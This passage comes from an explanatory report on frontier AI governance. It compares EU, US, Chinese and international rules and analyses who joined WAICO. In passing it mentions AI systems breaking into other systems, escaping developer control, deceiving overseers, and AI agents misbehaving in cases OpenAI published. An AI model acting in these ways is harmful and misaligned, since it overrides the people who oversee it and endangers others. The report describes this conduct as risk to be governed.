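| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
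| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the matter, and a final report within 60 days of doing so.

Companies have the most freedom in setting the level of risk they will accept. Two developers could get identical test results and reach opposite decisions, each in line with its own framework. The Seoul commitments have the same weakness, but in Europe a regulator can read the company's reasoning, examine the model and order changes. How strict the Code is therefore depends heavily on whether the AI Office has enough good testers to challenge a developer's judgement. According to the European Commission, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the office.

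### When capable models need less computation

The training compute threshold is popular with lawmakers because a company can calculate whether its model will cross the threshold before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But the threshold measures computing power, and better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less of it.

Suppose the imaginary company's engineers learn to build an equally capable model with half the computation. The new model needs 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, so the Act does not presume that it poses systemic risk, even though it is as dangerous as its predecessor. The general duties on documentation and copyright would still apply.

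The Commission can close this gap by changing the threshold or by designating a model below it, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Scientific Panel, based on criteria such as test results and the number of users. However, both remedies rely on the regulator to discover a dangerous model, whereas a developer above the threshold has to come forward itself. Any delay could be especially harmful with an open-weight model, because people may have copied it many times before the Commission decides anything.

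Lowering the computation threshold would cover more efficient models, but also many older and weaker ones that used a lot of computation inefficiently. Regulators could instead apply the duties only to models that tests show to have dangerous abilities, but they would then need another basis for requiring companies to run the tests. It would probably be most sensible to use computation to decide which companies must test their models, and the test results to decide what else those companies must do. The EU's system comes fairly close to this for models above the threshold.

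Training computation is also a poor guide to the capabilities of models that improve after release. An existing model may solve harder problems if it has more time for each one or is connected to better tools. Under guidelines that the Commission published in 2025, a company that adapts another developer's model usually takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the imaginary model, that threshold would be 6 × 10^24 operations, far more than it usually takes to remove a model's safeguards.

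### The Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima code and a European treaty

The Code of Practice builds on promises companies had already made. The sixteen organisations that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024 promised to assess their models' risks before and during training and before release. They also agreed to explain in advance how they would respond if a model's risks approached a dangerous level, and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. They could leave out details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but would share more with trusted parties such as their home governments.

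These promises cover nearly the same steps as the EU's Code, without its deadlines or a regulator. They also apply to companies that may never sell in Europe. Zhipu's signature matters because it put a Chinese developer under the same commitments as OpenAI and Google.

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, had published a broader code in October 2023 through its Hiroshima Process. The code recommends eleven actions to organisations developing advanced AI, including testing models before and after release, reporting incidents, investing in security, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. It also encourages research on safety and the use of AI against problems such as climate change and disease. It does not require companies to set a level of risk at which they would stop.

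In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a scheme for companies to report on how they apply the Hiroshima code. Participants answer the same questionnaire and the OECD publishes their answers, so a researcher can compare, for instance, how two companies organise outside testing. But participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not inspect the companies to check their answers.

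The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature on 5 September 2024. The United Kingdom, the United States, Israel, the EU and six smaller European countries signed that day. The treaty requires governments to assess and reduce the effects of AI on people's rights, and to give people a way to complain. It has no computing threshold and no special test for frontier models.

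The treaty can bind developers only through national measures. Each government must apply the rules to its public bodies and to companies acting for them, but it can choose how to address the risks from other private companies. It does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. In its first year, more than a dozen governments signed and none ratified. Even if it took effect, it would add little to what the AI Act requires of frontier developers in Europe.

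### American state laws

California passed the first American state law specifically on frontier model safety, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. The imaginary company, which used 1.8 × 10^25 operations, would have no duties under it. To reach California's threshold with a model of the same size, it would have to train on about 83 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

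Developers above the threshold must publish certain information about each new frontier model when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. California defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, that commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or that escape their developer's control.

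A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use only internally. This is useful because a company may use its strongest model for months before selling it. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

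New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a disclosure law. None of these states requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model. They can punish a company that breaks its published framework, but a weak framework may be easy to follow.

The information that California and the EU ask for overlaps enough that one document could serve both. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows what a hypothetical developer might write. It draws mainly on the EU's Code, but also on California's law.

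Congress could still override some state rules. In June 2026, members of both parties circulated a draft that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily block certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Justice Department had also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. That law does not deal with catastrophic risk, but the case shows that the federal government is willing to challenge states in court.

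### The American federal position

US federal law does not require frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Linklaters, the Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025 had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned work to federal agencies, including CAISI's tests of frontier models, but left developers free to decide whether to cooperate. It also called for safeguards outside the models, such as stricter customer screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. Six months later, Congress was still considering what to put into law. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that January, describes the hearing as informing future legislation.

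Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a process for reviewing models before release. Government agencies first develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides whether a model exceeds that threshold and counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the two sides can choose together.

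The 30 days therefore end before selected partners receive the model, and the public may not receive it until much later. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A shorter review takes less of developers' time but leaves less time for repeated tests. The EU's Code suggests a minimum of 20 business days, or roughly four weeks, for most evaluations, so a 30-day review could fit little more than one round of testing.

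The American process, unlike the EU's, uses a model's measured ability to decide whether it is covered, so using less computation would not exempt an efficient model. However, the tests cover only cyberattacks, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon might not qualify. A developer can also decline to take part. Under the order's own terms, its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

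*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agencies had finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or say when companies would use it. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train models to pass them. The case for keeping the general procedure secret is weaker, and outsiders cannot judge a review without knowing its rules.

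On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Each agreed to four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
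- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, a wider scope than the June order's. Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models do not break into other systems, which models from three of the signatories had recently done or nearly done. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Zachary Basu, Axios, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation that leaves open the possibility of later laws.

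In December the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to convene the board committee. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the audit took place much later.

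### China's rules on generative AI

China began to regulate algorithms before chatbots became popular. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In January 2023 the government extended registration to software that creates or alters images, sound and text.

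The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much computation was used in training. If a company in Hangzhou wanted to launch the imaginary model as a public chatbot, the company would need a security assessment and a registration. The same would be true for a chatbot trained with a thousandth of the computation. The Measures do not cover models that are used only for research or are not offered to the Chinese public. This leaves a large gap for frontier risk, because a Chinese developer can train a dangerous model, or offer it only to users abroad, without going through this process.

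Under technical requirements that a national standards committee published in February 2024, the Hangzhou company would first have to sample its training data and reject any source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful. It would then have to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight of the risks concern what the document calls violations of core socialist values, a category that includes subversion and separatism but also terrorism and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers.

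| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5 per cent refused |

A chatbot must refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled forbidden questions. Another test, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, allows at most 15 refusals in 300, so the chatbot cannot pass by refusing every sensitive question. Its developer must produce a model that discusses these subjects in a way the authorities accept. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 keeps this general approach.

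The company submits its results to the provincial office of the internet regulator, along with documents such as its service agreement and a list of blocked keywords. The provincial office can run its own tests on the chatbot before passing the application to the national regulator. Officials had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. A business that builds its product on a registered model follows a simpler local procedure.

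After launch, a company that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Regulators can order a company to make changes or suspend its service, and other Chinese laws allow fines. This gives China more direct control over a public launch than the EU or the United States. European regulators can intervene against a dangerous model, but the AI Act does not require companies to get their approval before release.

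China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. Generative AI services must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead people, such as realistic voices and faces. They must also place a hidden label in the file's data that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the company that produced it. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users if they find one. A user can ask for content without a visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The company must then keep a record for at least six months.

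### Chinese guidance and promises on frontier risk

China addresses the catastrophic risks that dominate the EU's Code mostly in guidance. The standards committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework covers faults in the models, harm from how people use them, and wider effects on society. The second version pays more attention to loss of human control and warns that models could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also discusses how flaws in open-source models can spread to products built on them.

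The 2025 version of the framework proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. These criteria are broader than a computing threshold, since a modest system that controls a power grid could rank above a stronger one that writes advertisements. But the framework does not require developers to report a system's grade, bar them from releasing models above a certain grade, or set penalties. It is best understood as a source for later standards and laws. In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law to include general support for AI ethics, risk monitoring and safety assessment. The amendment took effect in January 2026 but created no duties as specific as those in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

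In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety. Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments. The largest difference is that the Chinese commitments do not include defining a level of risk at which a company would stop developing or releasing a model.

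One Chinese document does include such levels. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risk. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for dangers that developers should not accept, in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their overseers. A developer that adopted it would do much the same work as a signatory of the EU's Code. The framework shows that Chinese researchers take these risks seriously, but following it is voluntary for Chinese companies.

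### Shared duties and the control of content

The same model would face very different rules depending on where its developer offered it.

| Authority | What brings a model under the rules | Would the imaginary model qualify? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation | Yes | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports and security, with fines |
| California | More than 10^26 training operations | No | Published information and incident reports, with fines |
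| US federal government | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Unknown until tested | An optional review before release to partners |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion | Yes, if the public can use it | An assessment and registration before launch |

Both the EU and China require companies to test before release, keep records, respond when something goes wrong and label some AI-generated content. Since August 2026 the EU has required companies to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a machine. A company could probably use much of the same labelling technology in both markets. Voluntary documents on both sides cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most of the work of testing for these dangers would be similar.

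The tests that companies must pass by law have different purposes in the EU and China. An EU evaluator might ask whether a model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. A Chinese assessor must also check whether it gives unacceptable answers about the Communist Party. A model that EU evaluators consider harmless could therefore fail in China for accurately describing the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A model could also pass every Chinese content test while being dangerously good at cyberattacks, which those tests aren't designed to detect.

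Content control also exists outside China. European countries ban some kinds of speech, such as incitement to hatred, and EU law requires large online platforms to address illegal content. The EU's Code treats manipulation as a systemic risk, but it covers models that could deceive or influence people on a large scale and does not give developers a list of political positions to protect. The American action plan proposed that federal agencies buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", and that CAISI check Chinese models for Communist Party positions. The purchasing rule affects only companies that sell to the federal government, whereas China's content tests apply to any company that wants to run a public chatbot there.

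This difference limits how far the two sides could recognise each other's assessments. A European regulator might accept a well-documented Chinese test for biological risk, since the danger is much the same in both places, but it would have little use for a certificate showing that a model gives approved answers about Chinese history. China could not accept an EU model report in place of its own assessment without giving up a form of political control that its rules treat as part of safety.

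## How the institutions compare, and which states have joined

WAICO had 38 signatories by November 2026. The 37 that had signed by early August are mostly developing countries in Asia and Africa, and none belongs to the EU or the OECD. Three of them, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, are also members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which a group of mostly wealthy democracies set up in 2020. India has not joined WAICO, although it has joined other institutions led by China. A study from just before the signing found that no established body combined open membership with a focus on development in the way WAICO planned to, but UNESCO comes close.

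### How fifteen institutions scored

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed organisation with fourteen other laws, declarations and bodies in June 2026, a month before the signing. They picked prominent examples from four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, the UN system, regional strategies from the Global South, and China's own proposals. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

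They first recorded who may join each body, and whether it restricts entry by region, technical capability or shared values. They then scored its formal structure from 0 to 5. A body earned one point for publishing a charter, and one more for each of four other elements: a permanent secretariat, its own budget, rules for voting and a clear list of members. To measure purpose, they gave each text 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of seven families of principles, and combined five of these scores into an index:

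orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index runs from −2 to +3 because three principles raise it and two lower it. A text that gave full weight to all five would score 3 − 2 = +1, so a score of zero does not mean an even balance. WAICO's +2.0 could come, for example, from full weight on the other four principles and none on rights.

| Law, declaration or body | Who may join | Orientation | Development (0–2) | Formal structure (0–5) |
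|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | Any state | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | Region | +1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | Any state | 0.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Guide by ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc | Region | 0.0 | 1 | 2 |
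| Seoul Declaration | Club | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Bletchley Declaration | Club | −1.0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPAI | Shared values | −1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| OECD AI principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0 | 4 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Shared values | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0 | 5 |

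Guey and colleagues then plotted orientation against breadth of membership. Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combined membership for all with a focus on sovereignty and development. Because the initiative is a declaration rather than an organisation, they concluded that no established organisation held the position WAICO was designed for. They also found that none of the eight Western and like-minded entries had the top mark for development, and six had zero.

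### How empty WAICO's position was

The finding is sensitive to small changes in the scores. UNESCO is open to every UN member and has the top mark for development. Its orientation of +1.0 is only half a point below that of China's initiative, a gap that a half-mark change on a single principle would close. Guey and colleagues describe UNESCO as near the centre of their map, but +1.0 is halfway between the centre and WAICO. UNESCO does differ in basing its work on AI on human rights, so it would be more accurate to say that no established body was at once open to all, focused on development and largely silent on rights.

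Some of the other scores are debatable too. The Bletchley Declaration scores zero for development, although it endorsed capacity building for developing countries. One team assigned all the scores, and its suggested next step is to test formally whether other coders would agree. The team has published the full dataset, so anyone can try different scores.

They also chose the two axes, entry and purpose, in advance because they considered these the most important questions about any such body. Other questions would have produced a different map. If they had asked which instruments bind companies, for example, the AI Act would have been almost alone, and WAICO would have been grouped with the summit declarations.

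Another difficulty is that the paper has to compare a proposal with finished laws. A proposal can be broad and generous, but negotiators of a legal text have to settle details. The paper tries to correct for this by taking each body's purpose from its founding statement and scoring its structure separately.

The signed agreement allows a rough check of WAICO's score. Its purposes and functions would earn full marks for development and openness, and SESEC lists respect for national sovereignty among WAICO's principles. Hárs (2026) noted in *WAICO emerges* that none of the public statements about the organisation discussed human rights. Addressing risk is one of its four purposes, which might be worth 0.5 or 1 for safety, giving a new total of +2.5 or +2.0. If a coder also gave half a mark for rights because of the words "human-centred" and "ethical", the total could fall to +1.5. WAICO therefore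 keeps its place on the map after the change from proposal to treaty.

It is less clear that the fifteen cases were enough to show that no other institution held the same position as WAICO. The obvious candidate is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with nearly universal membership that works on closing the digital divide. Guey and colleagues left it out partly because it is a technical agency and not a general body for making AI rules. But WAICO's own functions are mostly training, matching suppliers with buyers and coordinating standards, so the same argument would count against including WAICO. Guey and colleagues also say that the UN's technical agencies do not put sovereignty first, yet the ITU's constitution opens by recognising each state's sovereign right to regulate its telecommunications. Another similar body is the Digital Cooperation Organization, founded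 in 2020 and based in Riyadh. It has sixteen member states and aims to spread the benefits of the digital economy, though AI is only part of its work.

In a much wider survey, *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025), Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions. According to Guey and colleagues, the survey found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. The concentration in Europe fits the complaint that developing countries have had little say. The weak division of labour fits less well with the idea of an empty niche, because if most bodies do a little of everything, some of those outside the sample of fifteen may already do much of what WAICO plans. The survey mapped how institutions relate to one another, not what they value, and it was finished before the newest bodies appeared.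 Finding out how unusual WAICO is would require scoring the purposes of all these institutions.

### The signatories

The roster that SESEC published has 37 names. It counts Russia as an Asian country.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
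| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The later dates come from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), which confirms that these eight countries signed the agreement rather than acceding to it. On 9 November, Xinhua quoted the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that 38 countries had become founding members. Guo did not name the newest one, so the comparisons below cover the other 37.

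SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Based on ordinary population figures, they have closer to two-fifths of the world's people, or about 3.3 billion, and more than 40 per cent of those live in China.

Many governments came to Shanghai without signing. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counted official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations at the conference, which began the day after the signing. Compared with the 29 that signed, this shows that interest in Chinese AI was much wider than willingness to join WAICO on the first day. It doesn't show that the rest rejected WAICO, since attending a conference commits a government to nothing.

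### Three predictions

Before WAICO took shape, Guey and colleagues expected its members to be mainly developing countries that were largely absent from Western-led bodies. They also expected no political condition on entry and little overlap with GPAI.

The list of signatories supports the first point. A few, such as Brunei and Oman, are rich, but none of the advanced economies that dominate the Western-led bodies has joined. The agreement's open membership supports the second point.

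The third needs more care because GPAI's membership has changed. GPAI had 28 member countries, plus the EU, before it merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024. The merger added the remaining OECD members, bringing the total to 44 countries. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are on WAICO's list and on GPAI's lists from before and after the merger. Malaysia, another WAICO signatory, had been an invited member of GPAI.

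Three is a small number, but Guey and colleagues did not say how small the overlap had to be. One way to judge it is to ask what chance alone would produce. If 37 of the UN's 193 member states had signed at random, the expected overlap with the original 28 countries would be

37 × 28 ÷ 193 ≈ 5.4

and with the enlarged 44 it would be about 8.4. The real overlap is lower in both cases, but only the second gap is large enough to be striking. The same lists show that about 115 UN members belong to neither body. Guey and colleagues describe a field that is forming a "second pole", but most countries have not joined either one.

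GPAI is also only one of the Western-led bodies, and the two camps' memberships overlap more than the GPAI comparison suggests. Kenya was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Guey and colleagues classed as open only to states with shared values. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened, and China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

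The predictions were also easy to get right. China had opposed values conditions since 2023, so one in the agreement would have been surprising, and news reports had already identified the invited countries' regions. All three results would look the same whether governments joined because they shared WAICO's aims, wanted to please China, or saw that joining required almost nothing of them.

### WAICO's structure after the agreement

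In June, Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one out of five for formal structure, tied for the lowest score among the institutions they compared. The agreement supplied most of the missing structure, at least on paper.

| Element | In the signed agreement | In operation by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public charter | Yes | Signed, but not in force |
| Secretariat | Yes | No head announced |
| Budget | Sources of income only | None announced |
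| Voting rules | Yes | Unused until the Council can meet |
| Defined membership | Yes | Signatories only |

This gives WAICO four points for its design, the same score as GPAI and the Council of Europe convention. A generous coder might add a fifth for the rules on income, which would match the AI Act's score. A coder who counted only mechanisms already in operation would still give it about one point, for the published text.

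Even five points would not show that WAICO had much power, since it would still have no authority over companies. The scale is more useful for tracking WAICO's progress, because a named secretary-general or an approved budget would be easy to observe.

### Why governments signed or stayed away

Hárs, who teaches international law in Budapest, attributes many of the signatures to states' ties with China. Serbia has received large Chinese investments, and the Central Asian signatories are central to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Hárs argues that Ethiopia and Kenya owed China so much for infrastructure that they "had little choice" but to sign.

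Overall, however, debt to China is a poor predictor of which countries joined. Angola has borrowed more from China than any other African country, but it is not among the 37. Hárs was surprised that only ten African countries had signed by mid-July, given China's influence on the continent. Three more joined two weeks later, but about three-quarters of African states still have not, including many with large Chinese loans.

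Territorial disputes do not explain the absences much better. Hárs attributes the Philippines' absence to its conflict with China in the South China Sea, but Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei have competing claims in the same waters, and all three signed. The explanation may still be right for the Philippines, because its dispute has been unusually bitter and it is a treaty ally of the United States, but it can't be a general rule.

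Some governments may have signed because they believe in the project. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution shaping the future of global AI, according to Xinhua, though praising a host at a ceremony is weak evidence of belief by itself. Kazakhstan has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals and reduce dependence on China. Tokayev may sincerely admire WAICO and still want to work with both China and the United States.

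Several other signatories seem to be hedging in the same way. Serbia and Georgia are candidates for EU membership and would have to adopt the AI Act if they joined. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 called Serbia's signature a "wake-up call" for Europe in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by the Central European research institute CEIAS. Caster fears that WAICO will make China's state-centred approach seem normal, and that its members will then promote that approach elsewhere. Serbia's signature gives WAICO a foothold in Europe, but it is poor evidence that Serbia has changed sides, because Serbia remains in GPAI and is still an EU candidate.

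Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, suggests a more practical motive in the same collection, arguing that WAICO appeals to governments mainly because it might give them AI capabilities they lack. American policy on foreign access to advanced models had also changed quickly and confusingly, which could make China look like the more predictable supplier. A practical motive would explain why countries with politics as different as Brazil's and Belarus's signed the same text, and it would also mean that their support depends on what WAICO delivers.

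Thailand is not on the roster of 37, although its relations with China are good. Its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the opening of the Shanghai conference, praised China's role in AI and offered to work closely with it, according to a July 2026 notice from the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Hárs calls Thailand's absence a mystery. Thailand may want to see how the organisation works first, since nothing prevents it from applying later.

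### India's absence

India is the most important absentee because of its size, its large technology industry and its claim to speak for developing countries. Hárs suggests that India did not join because Pakistan, which used Chinese weapons in the two countries' last armed clash, was about to become a member. Another suggested reason is that India follows European regulation closely and saw the AI Act as a template. Hárs quotes no Indian official on either point.

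The first reason is plausible but incomplete, because India belongs to other organisations in which China has a leading role and Pakistan is a member. These include the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security body, and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded and in which India is the second-largest shareholder.

The second reason is weaker. In guidelines published in November 2025, the Indian government relied mostly on existing laws and saw no immediate need for a separate AI law, an approach that differs from the European model. If India did decide to copy the EU's AI Act, WAICO's agreement would not prevent it.

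India does not seem to object to the agenda. It belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, whose leaders issued a statement on AI in July 2025. Guey and colleagues scored that statement at +2.0, the same as WAICO. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are also BRICS members outside the 37. All three governments have accepted the combination of sovereignty, development and openness in the BRICS statement, which did not create a new organisation in Shanghai.

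Rivalry over leadership may explain more of India's absence. India hosted the global AI summit in New Delhi five months before the signing and used it to present itself as a voice for the Global South. Joining WAICO would have meant accepting China as the host of an organisation that also aims to speak for the Global South. India has also joined Pax Silica and may have wanted to protect its access to American technology, but Kazakhstan belongs to both bodies, so membership of Pax Silica does not rule out joining WAICO.

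### The Paris and New Delhi declarations

Summit declarations are another measure of alignment, because governments can sign them without joining or funding an organisation. About 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. At the summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

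A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration that emphasized wider access to AI. This time the United States, the United Kingdom and China all supported it.

| Country | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | WAICO 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
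| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

These countries align differently from one initiative to another. China and France endorsed the Paris statement, but the two governments with the best-known safety institutes did not. The statement made reducing digital divides a priority and also called for AI to be safe and trustworthy. Since European governments were willing to endorse a development agenda alongside China, their absence from WAICO must have more to do with the organisation itself, including who leads it and how little its documents say about human rights.

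The declarations are a crude measure, however. Governments may sign one out of courtesy to the host, and a text that more than 80 of them can accept is unlikely to commit any of them to much. The United States, for example, endorsed the New Delhi text while rejecting global governance of AI.

### What a signature proves

Signing the WAICO agreement was a bigger step than endorsing a summit text, but still a small one for most governments. Signatories pay no dues yet, and they can stay in GPAI, buy American chips or copy the AI Act. Signing may also lead to little further action, as with the Council of Europe's convention, which no signatory ratified in its first year.

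The officials who signed varied widely in rank. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers to the July ceremony, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the president's office. Two weeks later, Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while Iran, Sudan, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed through their ambassadors and Vietnam through its chargé d'affaires. All these signatures have the same legal effect. Having an ambassador sign is convenient and does not necessarily mean a lack of interest, though it took less effort and drew less attention at home than sending a senior official.

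UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. Hárs points out that Guterres did not explicitly endorse WAICO. His presence gave the organisation some prestige but did not commit the UN or any of its members.

Later decisions will show more about how much governments value WAICO. Ratification usually requires a cabinet or parliament to consider what membership would require, and a voluntary contribution uses money a government could have spent elsewhere. Sending skilled officials to the working groups would be a real sacrifice for a country with few AI specialists.

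## How far developers have kept to their safety commitments

Frontier developers have kept some of their safety commitments and dropped or delayed others. By November 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development unilaterally. OpenAI paused some of its training twice that year and published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving. However, it took almost a month to tell Australia about a break-in it had already recorded.

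### Who published a framework

The easiest Seoul promise for outsiders to check is the one to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Nine months after that deadline, the number of signatories had risen from sixteen to twenty, and eight had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Of the seventeen non-Chinese signatories, twelve (71 per cent) had published one. Three companies are too few to establish a national pattern, and five of the eight were not Chinese.

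Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a safety framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, urged Z.ai to publish one. It gave the same advice to Mistral, a French company that also signed the Seoul commitments.

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore measured the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. These criteria are much stricter than the commitments companies made at Seoul, so a developer could score badly without breaking a promise. They are still useful because lawmakers have begun to use the frameworks as a model.

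### What the scores measure

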